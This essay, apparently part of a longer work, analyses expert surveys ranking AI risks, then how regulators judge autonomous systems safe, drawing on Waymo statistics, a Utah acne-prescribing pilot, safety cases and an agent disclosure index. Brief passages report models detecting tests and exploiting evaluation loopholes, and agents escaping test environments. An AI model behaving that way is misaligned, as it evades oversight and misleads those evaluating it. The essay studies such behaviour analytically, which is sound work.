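Nobody can work on every danger of automated decisions at once. A regulator with 20 inspectors, for example, may have to choose between auditing banks' payment software and testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Many of the worst possible harms have never happened, so governments and funders have no accident records to compare and ask experts to rank the risks instead.

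A severity ranking alone can't establish which risk to address first, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. Suppose faulty weapons software could kill 10,000 people and faulty ambulance software 1,000. If the same budget could prevent either 1% of the weapons deaths or half of the ambulance deaths, it would save 100 people if spent on weapons software and 500 if spent on ambulance software. Rankings also depend on who answers and how the question is worded. They are good evidence of what a group of experts believes, but much weaker evidence of how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

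### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing others' reasons clears up disputes that arise only because people read a question differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

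For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
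| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, says the experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. They answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. Brackets show 95% intervals for the panel's average.

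| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Races that push developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
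| Weapons and cyberattacks | People deliberately using AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | AI unintentionally misleading people | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Under 10% |

The average scores are almost identical, but the chances of catastrophe differ widely. Suppose experts give one risk a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 20% severe, 40% substantial and 20% minor, and give another 5%, 40%, 45% and 10%. Both risks average 3.4. But each step up the scale multiplies the financial loss by roughly a hundred. If substantial harm costs $10 million, severe harm $1 billion and catastrophic harm $100 billion, the expected loss is about $20 billion for the first risk and $5 billion for the second. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than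 the average, and on that measure false information ranks well below dangerous capabilities.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Mitigation lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Even so, no risk fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: three from the table, along with environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). In their written reasons, experts often blamed economic structure. For example, the companies that build AI are the best placed to profit from it, and a technical safeguard would not change that.

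The estimates that fell most were among those that had started high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether experts thought these risks were easier to reduce or whether the high estimates had further to fall. The falls were more similar in proportion, at about 44% for dangerous capabilities, 47% for misalignment and 58% for competitive dynamics. Some experts may have roughly halved their initial estimates. One expert wondered how much bias influenced shifts of a round 5 or 10 points.

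The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. It judged users and the wider public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. One dissenter compared holding regulators responsible for AI-assisted fraud to holding judges responsible for crime. The disagreement may be partly about the question, which used a single rating of responsibility for the duty to act, the ability to act and the contribution to the harm, even though a regulator can have a strong duty to act without having caused any harm.

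### The risks closest to autonomous decisions

None of the risks most closely tied to autonomous decisions ranked in the top five for severity. For misalignment, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigation. The chances for the other autonomy-related risks must lie between 5% and 10% with mitigation, since no risk fell below 5% and only five stayed above 10%.

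| Risk | What it covers | Experts who knew the subject | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI acting against the goals of its designers or users, or against ethical standards | 125 | 9% |
| Loss of human agency | People handing over key decisions, or AI reducing their control | 127 | 5–10% |
| System failure | AI that performs unreliably when conditions vary | 127 | 5–10% |
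| Overreliance | People trusting or depending on AI too much | 111 | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures among AI systems | 109 | 5–10% |

The ranking may understate the importance of these risks, because they help to cause others. For instance, if a clerk stops checking the software and a fault then wipes out customers' savings, an expert could count the loss under system failure, overreliance or both. A few panellists made a similar point about multi-agent systems, and one called them a catalyst for other risks.

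Overreliance ranked twentieth for severity, but eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Only experts who knew the subject rated its severity, while the whole panel could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk may stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts worry about effects the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale supports the second explanation. None of its ten kinds of harm covers lost skill, weaker judgement or emotional dependence. If doctors got worse at finding growths without AI, the decline would register on the scale only after patients were harmed and somebody traced the harm to it. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which makes it very hard to reverse. That is a reason to act early, even if the harm over five years is modest.

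The experts also agreed little on the top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8% of the vote, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. PPC Land, a trade publication, put misalignment at 18%, but it wrongly named fraud as the top concern, so its figures may be unreliable.

### How far to trust the probabilities

A 10% chance for each of 18 risks is not enough to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if the risks were independent, but it could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone if they mostly described the same few disasters. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits two of them. Experts in the study were not asked for the combined probability.

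"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. The threshold is either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is about $12 for each person alive. One expert argued that AI scams had already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would reach the threshold by losing their jobs for a year, even if society as a whole were better off. An 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment seems low if it includes losses like these, but very high if it means a million deaths.

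A third expert asked whether to count all harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive test that their insurance does not cover, abandoning the formula might not help them. The same question arises whenever a machine replaces a person who also makes mistakes.

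The experts specialise in AI risk and were not selected for their forecasting record. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters did. They also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, but by that standard an estimate of 1% agrees with one of 10%. A few high answers can also raise an average. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the average is 5.9%, so most experts may not have put every risk above 5%.

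The recruitment method may have pushed the estimates up further. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer long questionnaires about its dangers. Among respondents who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe, and only five came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

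The researchers kept the mitigation scenario brief because they feared that details such as a budget would anchor the answers. One expert could therefore imagine voluntary testing while another imagined strict licensing. The fall from 21.5% to 12% combines the experts' views on how well policies work with their guesses about which policies governments would adopt.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and reviewed its design. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Still, a bank has an interest in how responsibility is divided between the companies that develop AI and those that use it, and two of the paper's many co-authors work there. The researchers have published the data, so outsiders can check the analysis, but they cannot undo any effect the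 bank may have had on the choice of questions.

These are good reasons not to quote 21.5% as a measured failure rate, but weaker reasons to ignore the result. Saeri and colleagues argue that many safety frameworks, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Even if the true figure were ten times lower, few dam regulators would accept it for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

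### Where $10 million would help most

Funders also need to know what their money would change, which the Delphi study did not cover. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about this across 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The specialists answered between December 2024 and March 2025, and rated only the areas they knew.

They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to respond to two statements about each area. The statement on *importance* was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on *tractability* was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the two averages:

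promise = average importance × average tractability

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
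| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Agent oversight came fourth, but its score is the most reliable of the five because nine people rated it. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have dropped to 18.4, the lowest in the table. O'Brien and colleagues also report that research on interactions between several agents consistently ranked highly, though it did not make the top five. They describe their results as directional, which is fair for samples this small.

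Multiplying the average scores for importance and tractability favours areas that do well on both. An area that scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability gets 5, while one that scores 3 on both gets 9. This method suits a funder with $10 million but can mislead one with more. Eight areas scored highly for importance but not for tractability at $10 million, including security work, such as controlling access to models, and efforts to understand how models reason internally. A government with $1 billion might reasonably start with those areas.

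Another weakness of the scale is that it measures agreement rather than the size of the benefit. A researcher who is certain that one project would reduce the risk by a tenth might give it a 5, while a researcher who thinks another would probably halve the risk might give that project a 4. The ranking would then favour the smaller improvement.

The researchers mainly invited people who had published in the areas on the list, and about one in ten took part. These people know the most about each area, but they are also the most likely to think their own field deserves $10 million, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures. The list left out law and policy, so the survey cannot show whether better monitoring software would do more good than, say, a stronger right of appeal.

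### A survey of AI safety leaders

A third survey went to a much narrower group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting, surveyed the leaders and thinkers who were due to attend. These people work on existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly.

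The respondents' median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. This estimate is not directly comparable with the Delphi results, which cover five years and a much wider range of harms. Respondents also interpreted the question differently, and some did not count a future as disempowerment if AI systems ran it according to human values.

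The organisers then asked which problems should get more or less of the community's resources. Support was strongest for work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, such as a government making its rule permanent, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more or much more of it. Respondents leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into the risk of AI systems taking over by themselves, mostly among those who expected highly capable AI to arrive later. When respondents chose up to three fields for significant extra resources, advocacy and policy were among the most popular, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

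The experts may still have been worried about misaligned AI. They were asked about extra resources, and a serious problem that already gets a lot of attention may need them less than a neglected one. Critics noted that the question was also ambiguous, since some people may have assumed the total budget could grow, and others that more for one problem meant less for another.

The same critics objected to the sample. The organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and given them a reading list that included memos on AI-enabled seizures of power. One critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, the sample would include few people who doubt that AI could end humanity, because they rarely attend meetings about preventing it. The survey is useful for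 learning where this community thinks its effort is misplaced, but not for estimating how worried experts are in general.

### What machine ethicists and safety researchers ask first

The questions in the three surveys fit AI safety better than machine ethics, though none of the surveys set out to compare the two fields. AI safety researchers usually begin by asking whether the system does what its designers intended and whether people can stop it if it does not, while machine ethicists usually start with who may make a decision, by what values, and who is responsible for the result.

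The order matters because a system can pass one group's test and fail the other's. Australia's Robodebt scheme did roughly what its designers intended, and the government could have switched it off at any time. Reviewers who checked only for those two things might have approved it, but asking who would be accountable to the claimants would have revealed the problem. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 are the opposite case. It was clear without a theory of justice that they should have stayed inside, and deciding whose values they should follow would not have kept them there.

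The Delphi study's list of risks has no separate entry for a lack of moral judgement. Its entry on system failure mentions moral reasoning as one of the areas where unreliable AI could do serious damage. That treats a bad moral decision as a kind of malfunction, which makes sense when a program denies a payment because of an irrelevant phrase in a letter. It fits much less well when people disagree about whether a machine should decide the claim at all, since greater reliability would not settle that dispute.

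AI safety and machine ethics overlap most on misalignment. One panellist observed that a model may be aligned with its user but not with society. A lender's software might maximise profit as instructed and still refuse loans to a whole district. A safety researcher who asks only what the lender intended would find no fault, so somebody first has to decide whose intentions count. Once a machine ethicist has settled that question, engineers still have to make the software comply.

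### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Experts also disagree about whether the harms AI already causes should take priority over catastrophes it might cause later. The two sides do not correspond exactly to the two fields, and the Delphi panel included experts on both sides.

Some experts put present harms first because there is direct evidence of them. Biased or faulty software already affects decisions about jobs, loans and medical care, and investigators can find the victims, measure the damage and check whether a remedy worked. One panellist chose unequal performance across groups, fraud and the loss of a shared reality as top concerns because they were already happening and did not "depend on speculative breakthroughs". Estimates of catastrophe can't be checked against past cases, and multiplying an enormous harm by a guessed probability can make almost any speculative danger outrank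 a real one. Work on present harms also gives regulators practice in inspecting systems and enforcing rules, which they would need in a larger crisis.

One reason to put catastrophes first is that some mistakes leave nobody able to learn from them. A government that wrongly stops a family's benefits can repay the money, though it may not be able to repair all the damage, but it cannot undo a million deaths. Another panellist chose risks that might become irreversible, including dangerous capabilities, and left out those that governance and technical safeguards would probably reduce soon. On this view, clear evidence of a catastrophic risk would come only with the disaster itself, while many everyday harms will lead to lawsuits, press coverage and new rules even if safety researchers work on something else.

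Much of the dispute depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose faulty medical software will kill 1,000 people over five years, and an AI-assisted attack has a 1% chance of killing a million in the same period. The attack's expected toll is 10,000, so it should come first if the same money would cut either risk by the same proportion. If the attack's probability is 0.05%, its expected toll is 500 and the software should come first. Researchers can't reliably distinguish 1% from 0.05% by surveying experts about an event that has never happened.

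The Delphi results don't clearly favor either side. Weapons and dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chances of catastrophe, but inequality and environmental harm, which people can already observe, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation. Some measures also help with both kinds of harm. For example, a hospital benefits from being able to stop its software quickly and reconstruct what it did, whether the cause is an ordinary fault or an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Other measures address only one kind of harm and compete for money and staff, such as testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons and running an appeals office for benefits claimants.

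The order of priorities should therefore depend on who is choosing. A welfare ministry should start with present harms, because it has good evidence about wrongful refusals, direct control over its own software, and few plausible ways to cause a million deaths. A company training one of the most capable models should start with tests for dangerous abilities, because it may be the only organisation able to run them before release. It should still be accountable for the everyday errors of the products it sells.

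## How a system is shown to be safe enough to decide alone

After choosing which risk to work on, a regulator must decide whether a particular system may act without a person approving its choices. Developers support their requests with crash statistics, trial periods, engineering arguments and test scores. All of these can reveal a system that fails often, but it is much harder to show that a system will almost never do something terrible.

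### Safe enough compared with what?

The least demanding standard is that a machine should do no worse than the people it replaces. A stricter one is that it should do better, which leaves a margin for measurement errors and for faults that every copy of the software shares. A third standard is that the machine should be as safe as reasonably achievable, which means its developer must take every precaution unless the cost is out of proportion to the harm it prevents. British law has long required employers to protect their workers to a similar standard.

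Driverless cars that cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60 meet the first two standards. If a cheap extra sensor would prevent 20 of the 60 deaths, the cars fail the third standard until the company installs the sensor. The third standard can also be the weakest, because a surgical robot might be as safe as anyone can make it and still kill more patients than surgeons do. Regulators who use this standard therefore usually set a maximum level of risk as well.

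Whether a system is safe enough also depends on what it is compared with. An average across all drivers includes drunk ones, but someone choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one wants a comparison with sober professionals. A patient who cannot afford a dermatologist might do better with mediocre software than with no treatment.

### How much failure-free experience proves

Suppose a car has a fatal crash at an average rate of R per mile, and the crashes are independent. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nR) when R is small. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, a tester needs so many miles that a car with a rate of R would have had at most a 1 − C chance of getting through them without a death. Setting e^(−nR) equal to 1 − C gives

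n = −ln(1 − C)/R

To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than R deaths per mile, it must drive about 3/R miles without a death, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013, and found that a system would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

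A single death during the test raises the requirement sharply. The table extends the calculation, treating each death as a separate event.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. For a car about as safe as human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths (the square of 1.96/0.2). That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even longer because they would cause fewer deaths. Injuries are much easier to study. Fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is below the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100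 million miles.

The formula assumes that test conditions resemble those in actual use. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that the test cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Their software must also stay the same, because an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

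A 95% confidence level also does not mean a 95% chance that the car is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* explains that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and has driven 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who initially gave the dangerous possibility a 10% chance should now give it about 1.4%. A sceptic who began at 50% should still give it 11%. The sceptic could reasonably ask for the engineer's other evidence before asking for more miles.

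### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest public record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. That is just under Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Their figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles, and it uses the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw conclusions about deaths, and does not report them separately from serious injuries.

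The evidence is much stronger for injuries. The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are approximate because they come from the company's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
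| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo built the human comparison from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figure because, according to a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. For its own cars, it used the crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator.

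This last adjustment could overstate Waymo's advantage, because it raises the human rate from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower than the human rate. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows an 82% reduction.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, partly addresses this. The driverless cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent cars. Nobody has a good estimate of how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo's cars can't be compared with those drivers directly. But if such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's cars would still have about 48% fewer than they would, even without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

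Waymo also chose the method and published the results. The company replies that its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. This makes invented numbers unlikely, but outsiders can check only what the data contain. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Crash statistics do not include such an incident because the car did not touch the ambulance.

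The average also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the figures can't show how many of these rear-end crashes its software could have prevented.

The comparison leaves out freeways. California barred Waymo's cars from them on 11 November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which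 still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The 82% figure covers only city streets, so the freeway failures don't refute it, but they are a reason for a regulator not to extend it to other roads. Even if the comparison had included freeways, incidents without a collision would not have changed it. California acted on a warning that was absent from the injury statistics, which is sensible when waiting for it to appear there could mean waiting for a crash at 65 mph.

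### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator can also grant a system autonomy in stages, based on how well it performs. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began offering Utah residents acne prescriptions that its software writes. Patients fill in a medical history and scan their faces, and the app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. It excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, among others, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

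| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before it reaches a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, after the software has sent it |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of at least 10% |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two conditions for passing a stage, in addition to reaching the required number of patients. The physicians must agree with at least 95% of the software's prescriptions, and the software must identify every "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug.

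Suppose the first 500 patients pass without a serious error. By the formula above, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, the company would see 600 serious errors if it treated 100,000 people. The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%.

The hard-stop condition provides even less evidence than the number of patients suggests, because only patients with a hard stop can test it. If five of the first 100 patients have one, a perfect result is compatible with software that misses up to 45% of such patients. With 25 among the first 500, the limit is still 11%. The company could learn much more by running the software on a few thousand invented patients who should all be refused.

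Luck affects the 95% condition too. Software that agrees with physicians only 92% of the time has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100 cases. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, since two good doctors may choose different creams for the same face. And if the software were better than the doctors, its better choices would count as disagreements.

In the last stage, faults may take longer to find. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 patients a month, physicians check 100 of them, and 0.6% of prescriptions contain a serious error. Six patients a month would receive a faulty prescription, but the physicians would have only a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would need about five months for a 95% chance, and by then 30 patients would have been affected. Patients may report a problem sooner, and Nolla must tell the state about harmful reactions within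 24 hours. Such reports would help if a drug caused a rash, but not if the software mistook a cancer for a spot.

These limits would be alarming if the software prescribed heart drugs. The main protection for patients is that it can prescribe only a short list of acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. In the company's internal tests, the software agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At that rate, it would disagree with doctors in up to 400 of 10,000 cases, and outsiders would need to know how many of those disagreements were dangerous.

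Critics object to the staged approach. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own. Continuous review would not guarantee safety either, since reviewers miss errors and sometimes overrule correct decisions. The stronger criticism is that the thresholds allow fewer reviews before anyone has good evidence about rare errors.

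Utah has kept some other controls. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement, and Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state has also recruited outside evaluators for its medical pilots. An evaluator who can see the individual disagreements could judge the software far better than someone who sees only the percentage.

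### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Rare dangers emerge slowly through experience, so engineers also look for them in advance. In a hazard analysis, they list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and choose a precaution against it. They can work forwards from the failure of a part to its effects, or backwards from a harm to the events that would have to combine to cause it.

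An imaginary acne service can prescribe a list of drugs, including one that is unsafe in pregnancy. That drug reaches a pregnant patient only if the questionnaire fails to reveal the pregnancy and the pharmacist fails to catch it. If 1% of patients are pregnant and each check misses one case in ten, then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of patients, or one in 10,000, are pregnant and receive the drug.

That multiplication assumes the two checks fail independently. Suppose half of the patients the questionnaire misses do not yet know they are pregnant. They will give the pharmacist the same wrong answer, so the risk rises to about one in 1,800. A third question about pregnancy would not help them, but taking the drug off the list would remove the hazard.

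A safety case then combines the hazard analysis with test results and other evidence in an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo prepares one to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" before it puts cars on the road without drivers, and uses its crash statistics afterwards to check whether that judgement was right. For the imaginary acne service, the main claim might be that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will receive a dangerous prescription. The company could argue for it in four steps:

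1. The hazard analysis covers every likely way for the software to issue a dangerous prescription. Dermatologists and pharmacists have checked the list independently.
2. The software makes such errors in fewer than one case in 1,000. It made none in 3,000 realistic test cases, which is just enough for 95% confidence.
3. Real patients will resemble the test cases. The company has compared their ages, skin types and medical histories.
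4. If errors become more common, the company will notice and stop the software before many patients are harmed. Physicians check a random sample, and the staff have practised a shutdown.

Setting out the argument lets a reviewer challenge each step separately. The first step is the hardest to defend, because nobody can test for a hazard that nobody thought of. The design of Uber's self-driving car did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so a safety case built on the same assumption could have looked complete.

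The second step fails if the developers used the 3,000 cases to improve the software. Suppose they ran the test, corrected the errors it revealed, and repeated it until no errors remained. The perfect score would show that they had fixed the faults they found, but not how many others remained. They would need 3,000 new cases to estimate that. The third step fails under distribution shift, such as when an advertising campaign brings in patients with conditions that were rare in the test. The fourth might fail because the sample is too small to reveal a problem in time, as in the Utah calculation.

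Doubts about the steps also accumulate. If each of the four steps has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how the possible mistakes overlap. A reader who finds every step convincing may therefore still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. One remedy is to pay an independent team to argue that the system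 is unsafe, and to publish the developer's replies.

### What benchmarks and randomised trials add

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, and nobody gets hurt when the system fails one. Developers can repeat it for every new version and include situations that are rare in ordinary use. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

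This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road statistics cannot yet provide. But the test consists of crashes that people caused, so it leaves out new kinds of crash that only software would cause, such as the Uber crash in Tempe.

Language models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently in tests, the formula for failure-free experience no longer works, however many cases the test contains. A thousand good answers from a model that detects a test may be poor evidence of what it will do when a customer's money is at stake. Testers can make the cases more realistic, or study a random sample of the system's decisions in real use.

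A randomised trial tests the whole arrangement in practice. Researchers might randomly assign some acne patients to the software and others to a doctor, then compare their skin, side effects and missed diagnoses six months later. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the groups arise because the software had healthier patients. The trial could also reveal harms and benefits that a review of prescriptions would miss, such as patients giving up treatment because they never speak to anyone, or starting months earlier because they don't have to wait.

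The choice of comparison group also matters here, because the software could do worse than prompt treatment by a dermatologist but better than the usual waiting list. A trial against prompt treatment would show whether the software can replace a dermatologist, and a trial against the waiting list would show whether introducing it helps patients now.

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the serious error rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group, and about 47,000 to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. A trial also covers only one version of the software, which the developer may have replaced before the results appear. If the changes are small and the new version passes the same benchmarks, regulators could accept the old results, but a change to the drug list or the kind of patient would require new evidence.

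### What the makers of AI agents disclose

Customers and regulators can weigh such evidence only if they can see it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records public information on the design, testing and safety of 30 widely used general-purpose AI agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

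| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The researchers looked only for published information and did not test the agents. A company may have run careful tests and kept the results private, perhaps because publishing them would help attackers. The index describes the situation at the end of 2025, and some developers may have published more since. Still, a bank deciding whether an agent is safe enough to handle its payments cannot use results it has not seen.

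More autonomous agents did not come with more safety information. Agents that operate a web browser were among the most autonomous in the index, and some gave users little chance to intervene once a task had begun. Staufer and colleagues found that 60% of the safety information they looked for was missing for these agents, compared with 44% for chat-based ones. For the browser agent Perplexity Comet, they found no safety evaluations of the agent and no testing by outsiders. Four of the 30 agents could act on their own but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

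Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and these companies do publish safety tests. But testing a model only on how it answers questions can't establish what it will do when it has access to a company's customer database and permission to send emails. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and the instructions its users give it.

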